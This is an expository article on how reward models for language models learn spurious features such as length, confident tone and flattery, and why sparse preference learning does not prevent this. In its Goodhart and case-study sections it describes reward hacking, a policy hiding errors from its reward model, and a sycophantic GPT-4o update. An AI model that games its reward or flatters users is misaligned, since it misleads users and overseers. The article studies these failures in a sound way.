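# Spurious features in reward models: why sample-efficient preference learning can still misgeneralise

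## Reward models, preference data and Goodhart's law

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and paying people to judge every response during training would cost far too much. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train the language model or filter its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

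The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the value the response actually has. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from true reward to proxy as lossy compression, because it reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to a single number, and very different responses can get the same score. Some properties of a response, such as its length or its agreement with the user, correlate with human approval but are not what people value. A reward model that gives weight to these properties can predict human choices well and still be a bad thing to optimise.

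### Fitting a score to comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one an annotator preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Both responses usually come from the language model itself, after a first round of training on good demonstrations, so the comparisons cover little beyond the kind of response that this early model tends to write.

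To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator has a 50% probability of preferring either one. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The model therefore allows for annotators sometimes picking the worse response. But it uses the same rewards for all annotators, so it does not account for people who want different things.

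Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

and training minimises its average over all n pairs. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in step with the gap when the preferred response trails. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Rafailov and colleagues spell out what follows: adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy (in this literature, the language model under training is the "policy"). A score of 4 means nothing by itself.

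A reward model is typically a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns the last internal representation into a number. This gives the form in which most of the theory works:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

Here φ is a list of d features, each a measurable property of the response or a direction in the model's internal representation, and w holds the learned weights. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the result is P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))). That is ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs and the annotator's choice as the outcome. A feature that takes the same value in both responses drops out, and the pair carries no information about its weight. (In a real network, training usually changes φ as well as w, so the linear picture is a simplification.)

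In this example, responses have two features, accuracy and length, both measured in standard deviations from the average response. Response A has accuracy 1.0 and length 1.5. Response B has accuracy 0.5 and length −0.5. The difference A − B is (0.5, 2.0), so A is somewhat more accurate and much longer. The annotator prefers A. The current weights are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, so r(A) = 1.3 and r(B) = 0.4. The gap is 0.9, which gives the observed choice a predicted probability of σ(0.9) = 0.71 and a loss of 0.34.

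Other weights give exactly the same result. The last column below adds a second pair, in which response C is one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation shorter than response D.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | P(A preferred to B) | P(C preferred to D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| (0, 0.45) | 0.71 | 0.39 |

A reward model that scores only accuracy and one that scores only length give the same ranking on the first pair but opposite rankings on the second.

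Suppose that people judging this prompt care only about accuracy, so the true weights θ* are (1.8, 0), and that training starts from exactly those weights. One gradient step on the label "A preferred" adds (1 − 0.71) times the feature difference, multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the accuracy weight rises by 0.14 and the length weight by 0.58. A correct label has moved a correct model towards length because the two responses differ most in length. Over many annotations of the same pair, the error cancels because 71% of the labels move the weights one way by 0.29 times the difference, and the other 29% move them back by 0.71 times the difference. A handful of labels may not split in those proportions, so the error can remain.

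### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses without retraining the language model. The standard measure of that shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the new policy π, where π_ref is the original policy, also called the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats (the natural-log unit of information) at n = 16. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used n up to 60,000, which still gives only about 10 nats.

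Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this would carry the policy a long way from anything the annotators compared, so developers subtract a penalty:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution,

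π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π*. Some rearranging turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The policy does not affect the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best available choice is to make it zero by setting π = π*. In practice Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive even to estimate well, and developers approach the optimum by trial and error with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

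The formula also shows how a modest weight can matter. Suppose two responses are equally accurate and equally likely under π_ref, but one is a standard deviation longer. With the weights (1.0, 0.2) from above and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the longer one e² ≈ 7 times as often. With β = 0.05, it produces the longer one e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does the fitting and the optimising in one step. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z(x). Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs:

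−log σ(β·log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have no separate reward model to inspect, but they still fit an implicit reward to the same comparisons, and that reward still gives weight to length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, in experiments with DPO and related methods, that smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

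### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for what can go wrong. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was reworking a line that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier, and Gao and colleagues credit Hoskin with the modern formulation. Campbell's law, about the corruption of social indicators, arguably came before Goodhart's.

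That last point is from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which splits the law into four mechanisms. Each has a counterpart in reward models.

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. If the reward model's score is true quality plus random error, the top response out of a hundred probably owes part of its place to a lucky error.
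- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better among the 100- to 400-word answers that annotators compared, while a 3,000-word answer is merely exhausting.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy, and the intervention does nothing for the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but a policy that pads its answers adds length and no information.
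- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own games the metric. A policy capable of modelling its reward model could write responses that hide their errors from it.

The regressional kind is the most certain to occur and the mildest. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact metric. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, in expectation, one point better than average. Under those assumptions, true reward keeps rising as the proxy rises. Regressional error of this kind therefore cannot explain their measurements, in which true reward peaked and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal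 kind is harder to foresee because the behaviour changes sharply.

Length is hard to assign to a single category. Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant. In their causal example, which involves selection, length and quality share a cause, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimising against it yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not count that as causal, because their definition of causal failure requires an intervention. Under their definitions, selecting from existing responses while overlooking a shared cause is a regressional or extremal failure. Best-of-n would then be regressional or extremal, while a policy that has learned to pad would arguably be causal, even though the reward model gives length the same weight in both cases.

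In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to find adversarial Goodhart effects because their models were too weak to act adversarially, and they warned that their results might not extrapolate to models that could. Four years later, Wang and colleagues put manipulation of the judge and concealed errors in a separate class in their taxonomy of reward hacking.

### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

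Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, so that accuracy rises on those examples and drops on held-out ones. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that overfitting is a difference in accuracy on the same task between two splits of the data, whereas in over-optimisation the policy improves at the proxy even on validation data, but the proxy diverges from what users want.

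Lambert concludes that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. That seems right for the policy but is less clear for the reward model. If a reward model is accurate on the responses people compared but wrong on those the optimised policy produces, it has failed to generalise to a distribution that the held-out pairs did not sample. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

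Held-out comparisons detect overfitting. To check for over-optimisation, Anthropic split the preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with both, as Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but it is much weaker against errors that both halves share. If annotators favoured long answers throughout, both reward models will reward length, and the two scores can climb together while the answers get worse.

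Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, that made it endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI rolled the update back three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's post-mortem, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Some expert testers said that it felt off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy.

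*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that, for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard fit converges as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on that fit can still fail. A reward model that learns quickly from few comparisons and does well on held-out ones may therefore still be the wrong target to optimise.

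## What makes a feature spurious

A core feature helps determine how good a response is, while a spurious feature only correlates with the preference labels. Researchers need a more exact definition to apply this distinction to length or tone, and the literature has two.

### Two definitions

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, split the feature list φ into a core part and a spurious part. They assume that changing a response's spurious features while holding its core features fixed does not change human preferences. This definition is interventional because it concerns the effect of editing a response. One could test whether length is spurious by padding a response to twice its size, without adding or removing information, and asking people to compare again. If their preferences do not change, length is spurious. In the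 linear model, the assumption means that the true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define spuriousness from the patterns in a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which they call the audit distribution. Writing R for the true reward, feature i is spurious if

E[R | prompt, all features] = E[R | prompt, all features except i].

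Feature i is spurious if, once the other features are known, it gives no further information about the expected true reward. This definition is observational, so applying it doesn't require editing any examples, but the result holds only for the audit distribution used.

The observational definition also requires that, for nearly every response, another possible response differs in feature i and matches on all the others. Otherwise the other features might completely determine feature i. Leaving it out would then lose no information, and it would count as spurious however much it mattered. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is fragile for natural language. For example, a very short response has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely while length stays fixed.

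The two definitions can classify the same feature differently. Suppose true reward is 1.8 times accuracy, as in the earlier example, and accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.5 because well-informed answers tend to be long. Suppose also the feature list includes length but no measure of accuracy. Among existing responses, expected true reward then rises by 0.9 for each standard deviation of length (1.8 × 0.5, if the relationship is linear), so length is relevant under the observational definition. Padding a response doesn't change its accuracy, so length is spurious under the interventional definition. If accuracy is added to the list, length provides no further information about true reward, and it is spurious under both definitions.

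The observational definition can also make the opposite error and label a useful feature spurious. An honest "I'm not certain" makes an answer more useful, but a language model might add it mostly to wrong answers. If nobody measures accuracy, hedged and unhedged answers could have the same average true reward. Hedging would then count as spurious, even though deleting the hedge from any of those answers would make the answer worse.

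Lamparth and colleagues regard the causal notion as the basic one and their own as its "identifiable shadow". The two coincide if the features vary enough, no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the reward, and no effects happen to cancel. The padding and hedging examples both violate the condition on unmeasured factors, and the hedging example also violates the condition on cancellation.

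### Length, confidence and flattery

Length is a common example of a spurious feature, but one answer about a medicine may be longer than another because it lists three more side effects. Whether an interventional test classes length as spurious depends on which other features are listed. If detail is listed as a separate core feature, the test holds it fixed, so any extra length is padding and length is spurious. If detail is not listed, length serves as a proxy for it and has real value. Lamparth and colleagues call such features partially informative and generally class them as relevant, so their list of spurious features is more likely to omit a spurious feature than to include a relevant one.

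The right length also depends on the prompt, so no single weight on length can be right for every prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which should ideally be higher in a summary than in creative writing.

Confident tone is harder to classify. Deleting "probably" from "this is probably harmless" gives the reader a clearer answer if the claim is true, but removes a warning if it is false. Tone therefore affects the value of a response, and neither definition makes it spurious as long as accuracy is on the list. But the value depends on whether tone matches accuracy, and a linear reward with one weight for each cannot represent that match. A positive weight on confidence raises the score of a confident error as much as that of a confident truth, so a reward model can go wrong on a feature that is not spurious.

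Both definitions are hard to apply to flattery that annotators prefer. Suppose two responses differ only in that one praises the user's essay, and most annotators pick that one. If "human preferences" in the interventional definition means the annotators' choices, then flattery is not spurious, because adding it changed their choices. Moya and colleagues do not intend this reading. They write that spurious features may well influence annotators, and one of their examples is annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses at fixed content quality. That example contradicts their assumption unless "preferences" means something other than recorded choices, perhaps what people would endorse on reflection. The observational definition avoids the contradiction by referring to the true reward R, but someone still has to decide whether R includes the pleasure of praise.

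### Wrong labels, and right labels wrongly extended

One way flattery can gain weight in a reward model is through misspecification, where the labels are wrong because annotators choose the flattering response over the better one. A reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly on every possible pair would still reward flattery.

A reward model can misgeneralise even when every label is correct. Suppose the users in the training data are mostly right about the facts, so the more accurate response usually agrees with them. Annotators choose that response for its accuracy, but the reward model puts some of the weight on agreement. The mistake becomes visible only when a user is wrong.

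One way to tell the cases apart is to collect pairs in which the response that agrees with the user is the worse one. If annotators still choose it, the problem is in the labels. If annotators reject it but the reward model scores it higher, the reward model has misgeneralised. Moya and colleagues mean this second failure when they say that preference optimisation can go wrong even without a misspecified objective.

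Both problems seem to occur in real datasets. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of them, including one from LMArena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. The largest effect they found in the LMArena data was that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly voted against the refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversals, and its other scores did not fall. The voters presumably got the answers they wanted, so these labels are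 wrong only by the standard of a developer who wants a safe model.

A likely case of misgeneralisation comes from Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 points. Since 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning, Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism explains this. The examples suggest that responses brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the prompt. Annotators were right to mark down a digression, but a reward model that learned a general penalty on the subject would misjudge answers to someone who asks how to cut emissions.

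### Why comparisons alone cannot settle it

A comparison shows which response someone chose but not why. In the earlier example, a reward model that scores only accuracy and one that scores only length fitted the first pair equally well. Adding more pairs in which the two features differ in the same proportion would never distinguish the two models. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that many reward functions explain the same comparisons at any sample size. They add that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

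Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out assumptions under which comparisons would reveal what causes people's choices. They treat a prompt with two responses as a treatment given to an annotator, as in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. The goal is to know which response the annotator would choose for any pair, including pairs that nobody has shown them. Their assumptions are:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the choice this annotator would make when given this pair.
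- *Unconfoundedness*: the prompts and responses a person sees are independent of how that person would judge them. This fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions than lay users and also like more technical answers.
- *Positivity*: every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing. This is hopeless for natural language, so the next two assumptions take its place.
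- *Latent sufficiency*: a limited set of features captures everything about the prompt and responses that affects the reward.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

If these assumptions other than plain positivity hold, the share of people who choose A among pairs with certain features equals the share who would choose A if an experimenter had set those features. Applying the inverse of σ to that share gives the difference in reward. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments might allow weaker ones.

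Latent positivity is the assumption that bears most directly on spurious features. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so there are few answers that are both, and the separate effects of completeness and brevity are hard to estimate. To measure the harm from such correlations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings of responses. They set the true reward to ¼ truthfulness plus ¾ instruction-following, generated the labels from it, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

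| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy hardly changes, so almost none of the growing failure in the last column shows up in it. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. Both features in this experiment are core, so the reward models presumably failed by dividing the weight badly between them. Every combination of features remained possible, and unlimited data would in principle remove the problem, so the result is about how much data it takes to separate correlated features.

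Confounding has a harsher effect. In the Anthropic dataset HH-RLHF, annotators judged one group of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so the type of prompt and the annotator's aim match perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with additional synthetic labels to test whether reward models could predict how someone interested in helpfulness would judge the harmlessness prompts, and the reverse. When trained on data with the original perfect match, all three of their models scored just below 55% on these cases. Two of the models had architectures designed to separate the annotator's aim from the features of the text, which helped considerably when the match was imperfect but could not make up for combinations missing from the training data.

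Even if every assumption held, a causal analysis would only identify what causes annotators' choices. If annotators choose flattery for its own sake, flattery is one of those causes. Calling it spurious takes a judgement about what a good response is, and that judgement has to come from outside the comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues make the related practical point that anyone who sets out to remove a feature from a reward model has already declared it spurious, whether or not the data could show it.

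### What reward models reward

The best-known findings concern length and sycophancy. According to Moya and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2024) showed that preference-trained models favour longer responses regardless of quality, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that these models agree with users' beliefs to gain reward. Later work has looked for a wider range of features, either by regressing scores on the features of existing responses or by altering a response and scoring it again. These methods resemble the two definitions, but they measure the learned weights w, not whether a feature *should* have weight.

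Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used both methods on a small open reward model with 435 million parameters, trained on HH-RLHF among other datasets. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was supposed to instil. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then regressed the model's scores on these marks, with a separate baseline for each prompt, and compared the results with those from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on HH-RLHF.

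Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness, an intended feature, from −0.85 to 2.09, so a harmless text now scored about two points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. The coefficient for eloquence, an unintended feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquent texts still earned extra reward.

The trained model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In some of these, the human label may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the model scored against it, compared with 86% of the pairs that both scored in line with it. It also rated 73% of all pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. But two language models could share a bias that the annotators lack, and Revel and colleagues found that some of the feature marks were unstable when a different model assigned them.

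For the altered-text test, they had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect, and the effect was small. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring the rejected response rose by about 13%.

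A larger model rewarded some very superficial features. Researchers examined an open preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, also trained on HH-RLHF. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers, with 32,000 features per layer. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers looked for the features whose removal changed the reward most, then wrote short texts to test them. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score, while web addresses lowered it.

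Removing the relevant features from the model's activations usually closed only part of the gap in reward, so the features did not fully explain the scores. It was also hard to alter the texts while holding everything else fixed. For example, "I don't know" received a low score partly because it lacked punctuation. The test texts were short and some were unlike anything in the training data, so it is unclear how much these features matter for ordinary responses. Many of the model's other features looked sensible, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

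*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on such features from the start. Its "positive" features include one for structured, analytical content and one for ethical considerations such as privacy. They are called positive because their activation correlates with human preference, so a reward model could be rewarding an answer for its analytical style even when the analysis is wrong.

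Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the preference data instead of the reward model. For each dataset, it learned 32 features of the difference between two responses, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and on average 19.6 of the 32 descriptions matched the feature well enough to keep. The researchers then tested the ten most influential features in each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 significantly predicted the labels. Across all seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop abstract on the same approach, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

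Some of the effects in Movva and colleagues' list, in percentage points and at equal length, are:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits critique | +12 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
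| PRISM (contested topics) | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | No personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |

Annotators reward definitive answers in the Reddit data but penalise definitive opinions in PRISM, so a reward model trained on both receives conflicting signals about confidence. In HH-RLHF, annotators may have disliked hedging because it replaced a helpful answer, but a reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty.

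These effects are correlations. Movva and colleagues say that they cannot be sure the features influence human choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it does. Accuracy is largely missing from their lists because they removed questions with objectively correct answers, and because the text embeddings (numerical summaries of text) they used probably do not encode correctness. People may therefore have chosen a definitive answer because it was definitive, or because it was correct, since those who know an answer tend to state it plainly.

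Spurious features also correlate with one another. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. If a reward model favours both length and sycophancy, these preferences partly offset each other on such posts. A regression that leaves out length will therefore underestimate how strongly the reward model favours sycophancy.

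## What sample-efficient preference learning guarantees

A reward model can have thousands of features, and training has to set a weight for each from a limited number of comparisons. If people care about only a few of them, a method that uses this fact should need less data. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out how much less. They call a reward sparse when only k of its d weights are nonzero. Their example is a smartphone buyer who looks at the price, camera and interface and ignores where the phone was made.

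Needing less data would save money and might also make reward models safer to optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a "gold" reward stood in for true preferences and supplied the labels for training proxy reward models. Under best-of-n selection, reward hacking was more apparent when the proxy had less training data. Some proxies matched the gold reward so poorly that selection lowered the gold reward from the start.

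### Error rates with and without sparsity

Yao and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and known, that the true reward is linear in them with weights θ*, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Write Δᵢ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i. The error of the learned weights w is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (w·Δᵢ − θ*·Δᵢ)²,

which is the average squared mistake in the reward gap. If the true gap in a pair is 0.9 and the model's gap is 0.7, that pair contributes 0.04 to the sum.

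Earlier work had established that, without sparsity, the smallest error any method can guarantee is of order d/n. Twice as many features therefore need twice as many comparisons. Yao and colleagues prove that with sparsity the order is

k·log(d/k) / n.

If we knew which k features matter, we would only have to estimate their k weights, and the error would be of order k/n. The extra factor of log(d/k) comes from having to find those features. With d = 2048 and k = 20, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets of 20 features. Identifying the right set takes about 159 bits, and each comparison supplies at most one bit.

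The proof of the upper bound counts these sets. For any single set, the probability that unlucky labels push the error above some threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. The guarantee has to hold for all the sets at once, and there are at most (e·d/k)^k of them, where e ≈ 2.718, so the probability allowed for each set must shrink by that factor. Because this probability falls exponentially, the threshold only has to rise in proportion to the factor's logarithm, which is k·log(d/k) + k.

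For d = 2048 and k = 20, the rates compare as follows, leaving constants aside.

| What the method can use | Error multiplied by n | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity | d | 2048 |
| Only 20 features matter, but not which | k·log(d/k) | 93 |
| Which 20 features matter | k | 20 |

Sparsity thus reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly 22. Doubling the list to 4,096 features would double the first value but add only 14 to the second, so a developer can include many candidate features without needing much more data.

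The constants are large, however. In the scaling that Yao and colleagues use for illustration, true reward gaps are at most 1, and the constant in their upper bound is about 1,300. In the example above, the 95% probability bound falls below 1 only after about 120,000 comparisons, while a model that gave every response the same score would have an error of at most 1 with no data. Worst-case constants are usually pessimistic, so the rates are more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how much data to collect.

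### Two ways to use sparsity

The most direct method is the L0-constrained estimator, which picks the best-fitting weights among those with at most k nonzero entries. It achieves the optimal rate if, in every set of up to 2k features, no feature is an exact linear combination of the others across the compared pairs. But it requires knowing k and, in general, trying every set of k features, which is infeasible when there are 6 × 10⁴⁷ sets. Yao and colleagues use it as a theoretical benchmark.

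The practical alternative is L1 regularisation, also called the lasso, which minimises the usual preference loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight leaves zero only if moving it reduces the preference loss by more than λ per unit of weight, so features with weak support in the data get zero weight. Ordinary optimisation methods can solve the problem without knowing k. In theory, λ should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and in a search over sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, the λ values with the lowest errors were close to this scaling.

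Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this method. The slow rate, √(k·log d / n), holds even if features are highly correlated, but halving the error takes four times the data. In the example with 2,048 features, it is lower than the d/n rate of an unregularised fit only up to about 27,500 comparisons, again ignoring constants. The fast rate, k·log d / n, is close to optimal and needs only twice the data to halve the error, but it depends on the restricted eigenvalue condition.

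This condition requires errors in the weights to change the reward gaps between the compared pairs. It covers every combination of errors in which k or fewer features account for at least a quarter of the total absolute error. For each combination, the squared change in the reward gap, averaged over the pairs, must be at least half the sum of the squared weight errors.

Correlated features can violate this condition. Suppose accuracy and length are scaled so that their differences within pairs each have a mean square of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between those differences. Moving some weight from accuracy to length then has an average squared effect of (1 − ρ) times the sum of the squared weight errors, so the condition fails whenever ρ exceeds 0.5. The correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback would be high enough to violate it, if differences within pairs are as strongly correlated as the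 scores themselves.

A stronger condition, called incoherence, requires the correlation between any two features to be at most about 1/(32k), or 0.0016 for k = 20. Even unrelated features usually have correlations above that limit by chance unless the dataset has several hundred thousand preference pairs.

When d is large, the restricted eigenvalue condition is also hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' assumption that the maximum length of Δᵢ is a constant that does not grow with d. Applied to one feature at a time, the condition requires each feature's differences to have a mean square of at least ½. Across d features, the squared length of Δᵢ must then average at least d/2, so with 2,048 features some pair must have a Δᵢ at least 32 units long. The constant in their fast rate grows exponentially with the maximum length and, for true weights with a length of 1, would exceed 10³⁰. The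 fast rate therefore gives no useful number for a layer of this size, though an analysis that bounded each feature separately might avoid this problem.

### Experiments

In their synthetic experiments, Yao and colleagues gave nonzero weights to k of 100 features, chosen at random. They drew every feature value independently from a uniform distribution and generated labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, L1 regularisation had a lower error than the unregularised fit, and the advantage was largest when k was small and when there were few comparisons. Independent features are the easiest case, because irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones only by chance.

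The language-model experiments used two preference datasets. The full rm-static dataset has 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses, while SHP consists of naturally occurring text written by people. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, they penalised only the last layer. They tried 13 positive values of λ and reported the best average accuracy over five runs, or three for the largest model.

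| Model | Dataset | No penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | rm-static | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | rm-static | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | rm-static | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-70M | SHP | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SHP | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SHP | 66.5% | 67.3% |

Choosing the best of 13 settings favours the penalised models somewhat. A smooth curve fitted to all the runs on rm-static gives a gain of 0.9 percentage points for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B.

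It is unclear how much of this gain comes from sparsity. The theory requires fixed features, but full fine-tuning changes them. The network could also multiply a feature by ten and divide its weight by ten, which would leave the score unchanged and reduce the penalty.

Training with a frozen backbone is much closer to the theory. The researchers kept Llama-3.2-1B unchanged and trained only a last layer with 2,048 weights, setting λ to 0.5/√n without further tuning. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% on rm-static and helped at every sample size on SHP.

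With 800 pairs, the penalised models kept 4.5% of the weights on rm-static and 4.2% on SHP. With 3,200 pairs, they kept 7.5% and 7.2%. The number of features with nonzero weights ranged from about 86 to 154. The penalty partly determines this number, so it doesn't measure how many features matter to people. Quadrupling the data halves λ, which lets more weights become nonzero, and the number rose on both datasets.

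All of these accuracies come from test pairs in the same dataset as the training pairs, so using a spurious feature that predicts the labels in both sets of pairs would raise a model's accuracy.

### Where a spurious feature can slip through

The theorems bound the average error over the training pairs, so weights that have no effect on those pairs do not count as errors. With 800 pairs and 2,048 features, the weights can change in at least 1,248 independent directions without altering any of the pairs' reward gaps. The L1 penalty discourages large weights in those directions, but such weights do not add to the measured error.

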